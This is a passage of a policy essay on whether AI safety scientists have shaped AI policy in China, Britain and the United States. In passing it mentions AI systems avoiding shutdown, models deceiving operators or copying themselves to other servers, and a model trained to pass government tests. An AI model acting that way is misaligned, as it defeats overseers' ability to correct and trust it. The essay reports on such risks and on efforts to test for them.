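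Surveys show a similar division. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, the median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad was 5% or 10%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more. Yet more than two thirds thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Only about 15% of those invited replied, and they did so in late 2023, so current opinion could be quite different.

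A smaller survey of 111 AI experts, Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), suggests that researchers may share a general concern without sharing the reasons for it. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain power and avoid being switched off. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Defenders of the dialogues may hope that more exposure to these arguments would produce more agreement, but people may also read about them because they are already worried.

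Officials do not need unanimity among experts. A 5% chance of extinction would be intolerable in most other industries, so two experts who disagree about whether the figure is 2% or 20% could still support the same safety tests. The surveys do, however, rule out the claim that AI scientists as a whole regard loss of control as likely.

Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to do for AI something like what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. Governments and organisations nominate experts to the IPCC, and a bureau chooses authors from them, considering discipline, region and institution. The authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument instead of voting. Where they cannot agree, they describe their uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary, and they can publish alternative interpretations. Bommasani thinks a consensus needs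 legitimacy, which comes from an expert process open to other scientists, and credibility, which comes from evidence and freedom from outside pressure. An invited circle like IDAIS may have the expertise, but it is not open to other scientists in this way.

Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS has a different weakness, which is that it depends heavily on funding from AI companies with an obvious interest in policy. He thinks rules on conflicts of interest could manage this. He wrote before the UN set up a scientific panel on AI, and noted afterwards that the panel's function was still unclear. An open process would also be risky for the IDAIS scientists, because it might find that the field disagrees with them or is divided. Even a strong consensus would not guarantee action. The United States has twice left the Paris climate agreement despite the IPCC's reports.

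### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Even experts with undisputed authority would face obstacles that the arms controllers did not. Governments owned the nuclear weapons and employed many of the people who understood them. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that private companies have a much larger role in AI, and that AI experts are more closely aligned with commercial interests than scientists in government nuclear programmes were. This affects two of the conditions. Financial interests may compromise some of the experts, which gives others a reason to doubt their authority. And a president who accepts their advice cannot simply cancel a project, as she could with a missile-defence site, but may need a law that the companies can lobby against.

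A second difference is that there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI system is. Negotiators could count launchers, and the seismologists in Kazakhstan could say how small an explosion their instruments would detect. Each side could dispute the numbers while accepting what they measured. With AI, it is unclear even what an agreement should cover. Lamberth and Scharre compare a rule against all military AI to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". They suggest restricting computing hardware as one possible way to verify an agreement. Hardware can be counted, but the amount of computing power a developer owns does not show whether its system will obey its operators.

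The civilian benefits of AI may be the largest obstacle. A country that gave up missile defence lost little that its citizens would have noticed, whereas McNamara expects advanced AI to improve health care and green technology. Strict safety rules might also slow American companies, and he thinks Washington will find the military advantages of a lead hard to resist. This makes persuasion at home harder, because people who want cures, profits or military power can all oppose the same limit. Experts would probably do better to ask for tests or narrow bans that preserve most of these benefits.

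The number of countries involved is also less favourable than during the Cold War, when the two superpowers could settle most questions between themselves and other states could follow later. McNamara considers the United States and China the clear leaders in AI, so for the most advanced systems two governments might still be enough to begin with. However, he also expects much of AI to be fairly easy to copy once developed, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing might only delay the spread of a dangerous capability.

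Even so, McNamara does not reject the comparison. He thinks rival powers could still agree to reduce risks step by step, because none of them benefits from unsafe systems. Lamberth and Scharre see one advantage in acting early. States have banned some weapons in advance, including blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space, and this may be easier while armed forces do not yet rely on them. The same could be true of AI systems that nobody has built, but it is less likely for systems that companies and ministries already use every day.

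## Whether Chinese safety scientists have changed Beijing's position

In July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's president, warned a conference in Shanghai about loss of control of AI. Chinese scientists in and around the IDAIS circle had been giving the same warning for years. If they persuaded him, China is the best current example of like-minded experts changing a state's position. That claim requires evidence that the scientists could advise decision-makers, and that officials who had not shared their fear began to act on it.

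### What access the scientists have

Academics are a normal source of policy ideas in China. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that academics supply technical knowledge and news of foreign practice, and often advise senior party leaders. According to the newsletter post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, not all policy comes from Xi, and what Matt Sheehan calls the "world of ideas" helps inspire and shape it.

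Xue Lan of Tsinghua University has the best access to the government. He is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and his institute recommends AI rules to the government. He also chaired a science ministry advisory committee that published ethical norms for AI in 2021. He signed two of the first three IDAIS statements, and the dialogues may have given him arguments or foreign allies. But he was advising the government before the first IDAIS meeting, so he did not get his access through the dialogues.

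Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on the same committee. He also directs a Beijing institute that appears to test Chinese models for safety. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and he gave the UN Security Council a similar warning that July.

Fu Ying relies more on her contacts. According to the biography in Fu's *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, she was a vice foreign minister, an ambassador in London, Canberra and Manila, and chair of the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature. She now chairs a security centre at Tsinghua that holds long-running talks on AI with American think tanks.

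Andrew Yao is the most famous of the four, but his influence on policy is the hardest to judge. In 2024 Xi sent him a public letter praising his scientific work, which shows that Xi values Yao as a scientist but not that Xi has ever asked him about the dangers of AI. The letter perhaps makes it safer for Yao to say alarming things. At the Shanghai conference that July, he told the audience that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

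The March 2024 meeting in Beijing between the IDAIS scientists and officials is even weaker evidence. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reported that the scientists had just compared the cooperation they wanted with Cold War efforts to avert nuclear conflict. The officials were reportedly enthusiastic, but an outsider can't tell from that how senior they were or what they did next.

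Xue and Zeng therefore pass the test of advisory entry, and the other two probably have some influence through their reputations. But there is no public record of their advice. Outsiders know Xue's titles, but not what he has told the State Council about loss of control or whether anybody there disagreed. By contrast, historians know what Jerome Wiesner told the White House about missile defence in January 1967 and how the government responded.

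### How China got a counterpart to the AI safety institutes

All four helped to build CnAISDA, and its history is the best-documented case of what the circle has achieved at home. Singer and colleagues reconstructed that history from dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. People who know how such a body came about often helped to build it, so the interviews may overstate their role.

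Much of the impetus for a Chinese AI safety institute came from abroad. Britain controversially invited China to its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the British and American governments announced the first two such institutes. Some of China's leading AI thinkers then began to want one of their own. The first public sign came in June 2024 at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research centre, when several Chinese panellists responding to the US-based physicist Max Tegmark said they liked the idea.

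Several groups then seem to have competed for the role. New institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, as did websites claiming to represent China's safety institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations with a name close to the one the network eventually took. CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit that Xue's institute co-hosted.

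Its form allowed most of the main contenders to join, so no single winner had to be chosen. The members include Tsinghua, the Beijing academy, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two bodies connected with the industry ministry. One of these two, the China Center for Information Industry Development, had done little on AI before. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent the interests of industrial development among the safety specialists.

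Fu became the network's main public advocate, and her arguments show how the idea of AI safety changed as it reached China. In an article for the South China Morning Post, she asked the leading AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks. She also disputed Bengio's warnings about open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. Fu accepted that these models might be easier to misuse, but argued that openness makes problems easier to find. Chinese companies are among the world's leading developers of open-source models, so her version of AI safety suited China's national interest, while Bengio's threatened it.

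CnAISDA has much less capacity than its foreign counterparts. The British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, and it tests companies' models for dangerous abilities. CnAISDA has no testing role, though some of its members have evaluated models independently of it. At the time of the Carnegie study, its website existed only in English. Its English name puts safety before development and its Chinese name reverses the order, which fits the view that foreigners were the main audience.

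The same three researchers wrote about the network again in AI Frontiers after the Shanghai conference of July 2025. By then an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency, had confirmed that the government backed it. At the conference CnAISDA held panels on topics such as verification and the risks of AI agents, which were probably new to many in the audience. It also reissued the safety pledge that Chinese companies had made in December 2024, with slightly more emphasis on the most serious risks. DeepSeek, the best-known signatory of the original, did not sign the new version.

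The network seems to have had a low profile in 2026. Five specialists discussed that year's Shanghai conference in the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford website about Chinese technology policy. They covered a new World AI Cooperation Organization at length but did not mention CnAISDA. There is no sign that the network has acquired a testing role. Its founders have been more visible. In the spring, for example, Xue and Zeng joined a Capitol Hill discussion organised by Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

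### What China's leaders have said

Human control of AI was an official theme in China before IDAIS existed. The norms that Xue's committee published in 2021 included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control", but these were only principles. The binding rules of the period covered recommendation algorithms, the labelling of deepfakes and, in 2023, politically sensitive output from chatbots. Even the chatbot regulation was less restrictive in its final version than in its draft, as the party looked for economic growth after its COVID-19 lockdowns.

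In July 2024 the Third Plenum, where the party leadership set out its plans for the next five years, adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The decision listed this goal alongside public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity, but did not specify the AI risks involved. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu province went further in People's Daily, the party's newspaper, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable. This is an early case of an official outside the circle repeating part of its agenda, although the official may have had other sources.

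At the World Economic Forum in 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that reckless competition among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious and serious threat that people ignore. The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI set out to collect statements that show willingness to cooperate, so the memo is not a balanced sample. Ding warned about rivalry between states, whereas the IDAIS scientists mainly fear the AI systems themselves.

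China's Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025, only its second on the subject. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Two months earlier, in Paris, CnAISDA had presented a document that proposed "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The document's Chinese version proposed early warnings but left out the thresholds. Singer and colleagues think the CnAISDA group may be influencing the leadership, and the similar wording gives this some support. But warning and response are also ordinary terms in emergency planning, so officials who already classed AI with pandemics could have thought of them on their own.

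Xi raised loss of control at another Politburo session in January 2026, during a discussion of future technologies in general. His Shanghai speech in July was the first known time he applied the phrase to AI specifically, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina. He said that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to the translation in MIRI's July edition of the memo. He also called for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The last three are almost identical to the Politburo's list from the year before.

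Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to DigiChina, sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" in how Xi talks about AI safety. Chinese leaders used to mention safety near the end of their remarks or in a brief list of governance topics. In Shanghai, Xi gave AI risks and the need for early warning a prominent place, and a few days earlier he had spoken about AI safety at some length to a national science conference.

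He returned to the theme at the White House on 24 September, saying that China and the United States had the ability and responsibility to develop AI well and control it well. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制 官媒：面对AI挑战须并肩作战*, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster explained that the part about control referred to misuse, malicious use and loss of control.

| What the IDAIS scientists asked for | Closest wording from China's leaders | Main difference |
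|---|---|---|
| Red lines that no developer may cross (Beijing, March 2024) | "Forestall loss of control" (Xi, July 2026) | Xi's phrase names a danger but forbids no particular system |
| Agreements and institutions for AI emergencies (Venice, September 2024) | "Technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response" (Politburo, April 2025) | The Politburo described systems that China could build alone |
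| Compulsory safety evaluations (Shanghai, July 2025) | "AI safety supervision and regulation system" (Third Plenum, July 2024) | The plenum specified neither risks nor tests, and it met a year before the scientists' request |

Xi's choice of phrase is the best evidence that the scientists had some effect. Loss of control was the subject of the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai a year before he spoke there. But the leaders have adopted the scientists' description of the problem much more than their remedies, and none of the official wording in the table specifies which models Chinese companies may not build.

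### Persuasion, standing abroad or political control

The case that Chinese safety scientists have influenced Beijing looks stronger if their ideas appear in parts of the state that have no obvious reason to flatter them. At least one example comes from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a CICIR essay from May 2026 warned of loss of control and cited Bengio's International AI Safety Report. An analyst there evidently found the report useful, though this doesn't show what the minister thinks of it.

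The party's own newspaper has also given the scientists space. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried excerpts from a conversation in which Zeng told a People's Daily commentator why safety should come first. At the end of July, People's Daily published an interview with Xue on AI risks and China's responsibilities, Pekingnology reports. These pieces give the scientists a chance to persuade officials who would never attend a dialogue. However, Zeng's excerpts appeared after Xi raised loss of control in January, and Xue's interview after the Shanghai speech. The newspaper may have wanted respected scientists to explain a line the leadership had already chosen.

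Lu explains the change differently. When Chinese models were well behind American ones, Chinese decision-makers thought the safety of the underlying models was a distant problem and regulating applications was enough. Chinese models are now close to the frontier. A country that wants to lead on AI has to engage with the concerns of people abroad, including the signatories of the 2025 call for red lines. Some of those people live in markets where Chinese companies want customers. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

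If Lu is right, Beijing changed its position because its circumstances changed, and the scientists supplied suitable language. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China sees a similar motive in the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. The IDAIS scientists had asked for an international body to coordinate safety standards, but Schaefer thinks this one is a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to get developing countries to use Chinese technology.

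Having AI models close to the frontier could also make Chinese leaders sincerely concerned about safety. Singer and colleagues point out that a dangerous Chinese model would be a bigger problem for the party than a foreign one that most Chinese citizens cannot use. A leader could realize this without scientists, but would probably still need them to explain the danger.

A third reading starts from what the party means by "control". Arcesati notes that the Chinese term for controllability has appeared in AI policy for years and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The day before Xi spoke in Shanghai, the party's leading theoretical journal published an essay that seemed to include preserving human judgement and power in its idea of human control. That is broader than the scientists' worry about a system its operators cannot stop. Arcesati sees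 one hint that Xi may share this worry, since he distinguished risks inherent in AI from secondary ones. But she finds it unclear whether China's leaders are concerned about alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the goals its designers intended.

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, gave the political reading more support in September. He listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime, according to Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that he described the danger as hostile use of AI against political, institutional and ideological security, and against weak points in critical systems. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, gives an example from the ministry's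 warnings in which the AI would be obeying its operators. The ministry warns that networks of AI accounts could produce convincing, human-sounding opinion so cheaply that they threaten the party's hold on power.

These readings can all be true of different people. A minister who fears foreign propaganda, a diplomat who wants China to look responsible and a scientist who fears extinction could all support a national system for monitoring AI. Supporters of the ABM Treaty had similarly mixed motives. But these people may stop agreeing once the government drafts a specific rule. Suppose it requires every model to pass a safety test before release. If the test consists of 2,000 questions, most of them about politics, it will satisfy the minister. But a model that answers them all correctly could still deceive its operators or copy itself to another server, so the test would do little to address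 the scientist's fear.

China also lacks the clearest evidence of expert influence, which is a government changing its position while its circumstances stay much the same. Chinese models became much more capable in the same years that the leaders' language changed, so the scientists' influence is hard to separate from the effect of that progress. The scientists probably did affect the wording, since somebody had to bring the idea of loss of control into official discussion and they were best placed to do it. There is much less reason to think that they changed what the leadership wants from AI.

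### Liu Chong's case for graded responses

Some security analysts now discuss loss of control in detail without accepting the scientists' preferred remedy. Liu Chong, who heads a centre for technology and strategy at CICIR, proposed an alternative just after Xi's visit to Washington. The South China Morning Post reported his proposal, and Choi (최) summarised that report in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* for the South Korean news agency Newspim on 30 September 2026.

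Liu argues that AI changes too fast for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous. He would replace abstract red lines with a system that adjusts the response as the risk changes. The two countries would first need a common vocabulary. They would have to agree on how much independent action by an AI counts as dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when growing risk should lead a developer to slow or stop training. They would not have to share model parameters or adopt the same industrial policy, and the arrangement should survive even if their competition gets worse.

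The Beijing red lines forbid any system that copies itself without human approval. Under a graded scheme, to take an invented example, a company might only have to record a copy that stayed inside a sealed test environment. If the copy reached other machines in the company, the company would have to pause training. If it reached an outside server, the government would have to tell the other country. Officials could respond to a small warning without choosing between a complete halt and doing nothing, and they could add new behaviour to the list without renegotiating a treaty.

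The weakness is that whoever can adjust a threshold can also raise it when a favoured company is about to reach it. Verification would be harder too, because outsiders can more easily check whether a developer did something forbidden than whether it judged a degree of risk correctly. The scheme also does not really avoid red lines, because if the two governments agreed on a point at which training must stop, that point would be one. Liu and the scientists therefore disagree mostly about order. He wants mutual understanding before comprehensive rules, while they want the prohibitions soon.

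His proposal also has features of a negotiating position. He thinks American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks, because many of the most advanced American models are closed to outsiders. He also thinks a few leading companies should not decide how the world governs AI. Both points would put the first burden on the United States.

Yet Liu's question about when to stop training is closer to the scientists' concerns than anything in the leaders' statements is. He also wants mature safety techniques to become public goods. In Venice in September 2024, the IDAIS scientists called AI safety a global public good. Xue had led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that made the same point two months earlier. On this point, the Chinese experts may have influenced the international dialogue as much as the dialogue influenced them.

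CICIR has no single position on the subject. Li Yan (李豔), who directs the think tank's institute for technology and cybersecurity, supports red lines, unlike Liu. Li's article *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？* mentions loss of control among the new risks that China and the United States will meet first, but it uses "red lines" to mean limits on how fiercely states compete. After the summit, in *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, Li proposed red lines for high-risk behaviour, alongside risk warnings and a system for reporting incidents. This use is closer to the IDAIS scientists' meaning, so the phrase has evidently reached CICIR. But a Chinese endorsement of "red lines" could refer to either kind of limit.

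### Whether binding rules followed

If Xi had fully accepted the scientists' argument, rules would probably have followed fairly soon, because Matthew Evangelista's work on the Soviet Union suggests that few people in a centralised state can block a policy once the leader wants it. Yet by late November 2026, about 19 months after the Politburo prescribed monitoring, warning and emergency response, China seems to have issued no binding rules on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Lu wrote after the July speech that China still concentrated on the safety of applications and placed only "modest requirements" on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that applications run on.

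Voluntary measures have not made up for this. Zhipu AI signed a set of international safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and two other Chinese companies signed later. None of the three had fulfilled the commitments when Singer and colleagues wrote for AI Frontiers. In September 2026 an article from CISS, the Tsinghua centre that Fu chairs, claimed that a consensus on the importance of safety was emerging in China and pointed to Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek. Fu's centre is hardly a neutral judge. DeepSeek had also declined to renew its domestic pledge the year before.

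Beijing also rejected American calls to slow AI development in September, Rao reports, although China Daily ran Zeng's interview under the heading "Better slow than sorry". Li compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country fears losing ground if it pauses alone, so louder calls to slow down lead every country to speed up. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, has said that China wants to fit good brakes before setting off, but that does not rule out developing AI as fast as other countries.

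Beijing may still introduce rules. Schaefer expects more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies can publish. Arcesati mentions media reports of possible restrictions on foreign access to Chinese open-source models, though she cannot tell whether the motive is fear of misaligned systems or of losing technology to rivals. Such restrictions would be binding, but they would be evidence of the scientists' influence only if they depended on how dangerous a model was.

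Requiring companies to report accidents would be a more modest step. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would need a domestic system requiring major companies to report AI incidents before the two could warn each other about them. China would then have to define a serious incident in law, one of the questions Liu raised.

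The most recent sign of official thinking comes from Fu Xiaoqiang, the president of CICIR, who has no public role in the IDAIS circle. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that on 26 November he wrote on the front page of Study Times, the newspaper of the party's central school, that institutions were lagging behind technology. He called for faster legislation on AI, data security and biotechnology, and for a national network that would use AI to detect threats in real time. This supports the scientists' complaint that the rules are inadequate. But the AI dangers he described were deepfakes, manipulation of people's thoughts and feelings, and biased algorithms, and he also called for stronger central party leadership over national security.

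## Whether safety experts have changed policy in London and Washington

Britain and the United States publish far more than China does about who advises their leaders, so it is easier to check whether safety experts gained access in those two countries. Both brought in such experts in 2023 and set up institutes to test advanced models. Both changed course in early 2025, but Britain kept much more of what the experts had built.

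### How the safety network entered the British government

In April 2023 Britain announced a taskforce on the most capable AI models, modelled on its COVID-19 vaccine unit. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned in the Financial Times that month about a race to build "God-like" AI. When he arrived in June, the taskforce's department had about 1,500 civil servants. The only frontier AI specialist among them was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join the government two months earlier.

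In London, safety experts easily passed the test of advisory entry. By September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce's advisory board included Bengio and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. David Krueger, an alignment researcher at Cambridge, helped plan the taskforce's research. One of its partners was the Center for AI Safety, the American non-profit behind the 2023 extinction statement that Zeng Yi signed. Hogarth reported to both the technology secretary and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak.

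The board was more varied than an IDAIS meeting. Besides safety researchers, its members included the deputy national security adviser, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The researchers therefore had to work with officials who mostly worried about spies, terrorists and cyberattacks. In this respect they were closer to the arms controllers of 1960, and working with security officials may have helped them later, when ministers wanted to talk about security instead of safety.

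The dialogues did not get these people their posts. Bengio was advising the British government by early September 2023, before the first IDAIS meeting at the end of October. The two groups are connected mainly through people's careers. Jade Leung, who joined Hogarth's team that October and later became its chief technology officer, had helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then based in Oxford, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. Fynn Heide worked at GovAI before co-founding the organisation that supports IDAIS.

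Critics saw such connections as a problem. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) points out that Christiano was advising Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety work, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where he then worked. The taskforce also worked with the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which he had co-founded. A government that takes many of its advisers from one small circle may not hear much disagreement, however good those advisers are.

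What persuaded Sunak is less clear. On 24 May 2023, he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that Sunak surprised them by asking why they had signed the extinction statement. The statement did not come out until 30 May, so either he had seen it early or the sources misremembered.

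If the story is right, a joint statement by people who already agreed got a prime minister's attention. But the signatories included chief executives whose companies could lose money if it alarmed governments, which probably made it more convincing than a letter from professors. Sunak also saw an opportunity for Britain. That June, he told a technology conference in London that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety".

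### What the experts' access produced

Sunak's government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The reviewers of *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, included Bengio, Christiano and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. In the summit's declaration, the participating governments, including the United States and China, accepted that substantial risks could come from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment was a specialists' term, so someone who worked in the field or had listened to it must have brought it to the negotiators. China accepted this wording more than two and a half years before Xi warned in Shanghai about loss of control.

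One of the summit's two lasting products was Bengio's International AI Safety Report. The British institute still provided part of the secretariat for the November 2025 update (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025), which listed Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang among its experts.

The other was the AI Safety Institute, the permanent body that the UK government announced at the summit the taskforce would become, with the same chair and advisory board. By the following May it had more than 30 technical researchers (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It had about £100 million in public money, roughly ten times the budget of its American counterpart. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three before their release.

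The tests depended on the companies' goodwill. At the Downing Street meeting, the three chief executives had agreed to give the government early access to their models but had not settled what access meant. Officials then asked for the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. TIME reports that the companies refused because anyone with the weights can run the model, and other governments would have asked for them too. The officials dropped the request when they found that they could do most of their tests through a chat interface.

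A company that could watch the tests on its own servers could train a model to pass them. The companies therefore agreed not to log the tests, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. To find out whether a model could help somebody make a dangerous virus, for example, the testers asked it about a harmless one that required similar skills. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that testers can find dangers with such tests but cannot confidently rule them out.

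Other governments copied the model. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, write that the British process heavily influenced the institutes in the United States and Japan. By November 2024 there were ten equivalents in an international network. This fits the last step of Haas's theory. But Araujo and colleagues also found that none of the first three institutes had regulatory powers. Governments had accepted that someone should look for dangers in AI models, but had not given these institutes the power to stop a company whose model was dangerous.

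### What Labour kept and what it did not pass

Sunak lost the July 2024 election to Keir Starmer's Labour Party, but the institute survived. In August 2025 Starmer made Leung his AI adviser, and she split her time between Downing Street and the institute. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reports that she replaced Matt Clifford, who had been vice chair of the taskforce's advisory board. People from the same team therefore advised prime ministers of both parties.

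Yet in February 2025 the Labour government seemed to turn away from AI safety. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the final statement of the Paris AI summit. Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, calls this a "sharp turn" that brought Britain into line with Washington. In her view, both countries' institutes now deal only with security, which means protecting AI systems from attackers, and not with safety, which covers every kind of risk those systems pose.

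The refusal to sign the Paris statement is ambiguous evidence of whether safety experts have changed policy. The statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI and contained no red lines. The British government complained that it was too vague about global governance and did not say enough about national security. Someone who feared losing control of AI could have made the same complaint.

The new name mattered to people who study bias and other social harms. Hogarth said the institute had focused on security from the start, but Fortune (2025) notes that Sunak had also asked it to study social questions such as the manipulation of public opinion. Work on loss of control seems to have continued. In February 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was testing models against red lines "including autonomous self-replication and deception", according to Westminster Brief.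 It had carried out more than 30 such tests in about two months. Neither self-replication nor deception requires an outside attacker, so Rachovitsa's definition of security does not fit the institute's work.

Both dangers are also on the IDAIS scientists' Beijing list. Self-replication is an unusual enough detail to suggest that experts influenced the British government, but the idea probably came from experts the government had brought in rather than from the Beijing dialogue. The Alignment Research Center's evaluations team had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for self-replication when it became a partner of the taskforce in 2023. The dialogue either reached the same idea separately or got it from the same people.

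A British red line is also weaker than the ban the scientists wanted. The institute can warn the company and the minister if it finds a model that copies itself without approval, but no law prevents the company from releasing the model.

Before the election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. An opinion piece in PoliticsHome later complained that more than a year had passed without even the consultation that ministers had promised. In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, declined to give a timetable, saying the government "does not speculate on legislation". Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when members of the House of Lords asked about AI legislation in July, a minister pointed to a bill on regulation for growth.

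The government's statement to Parliament on 7 September 2026, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), contained no frontier AI bill either. Narayan cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The institute's work had evidently reached ministers. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the next day the government made clear it would not support a backbencher's bill to ban superintelligent AI, though it was considering narrower measures.

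In October Narayan announced that the government would look at adding protections against loss of control to a cybersecurity bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised the announcement, telling ITPro that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

Leung had been the prime minister's adviser for a year by the September statement, so lack of access does not explain the missing bill. TIME suggests that Britain held back because it has little jurisdiction over the leading companies, which are mostly American, and wants them to invest in its weak economy. The institute also needs to stay on friendly terms with the companies, because without a law they can withdraw their models. Irving said this was hard to avoid in a voluntary system. The experts had persuaded ministers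 to spend money on understanding the risk, but a binding rule would have threatened things ministers wanted more, such as investment.

### Posts and policy under Biden

Christiano's appointment attracted the most attention in Washington. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* treated his arrival as part of a wider pattern of influence by effective altruists.

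Others came through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, a think tank that started with Open Philanthropy money. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, worked on technology and national security in Joe Biden's White House until 2022, when he left to run RAND. Ben Buchanan, a researcher at the center, became the White House's special adviser on AI. Their place in the safety network is debatable, because they cared at least as much about keeping America ahead of China. But like the strategists of 1960, they could talk to both the safety researchers and the people who ran defence policy.

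Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The Daily Beast claims that RAND, which had taken $25 million from Open Philanthropy, heavily shaped the order. The publication is a hostile source, and RAND had advised governments on technology for decades before effective altruism existed. Still, the order contained a binding measure of the sort safety experts wanted. Britain had no such rule, though it had given the experts a larger institute.

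In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. In October Biden issued a national security memorandum directing the institute to test new frontier models and to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations. None of this required Congress to pass a law.

### What ended and what survived after January 2025

Donald Trump revoked the executive order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. In June his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". According to Rachovitsa, NIST also told the outside scientists working with the centre to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them. She adds that the United States did not take part in the international network's second and third joint testing exercises. The other members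 rejected an American and British proposal to rename the network, but in December the network dropped "safety" from its name.

On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Two months earlier in Shanghai, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) had called for an international body to coordinate safety standards. Their proposal therefore had no prospect of American support, whatever China's position.

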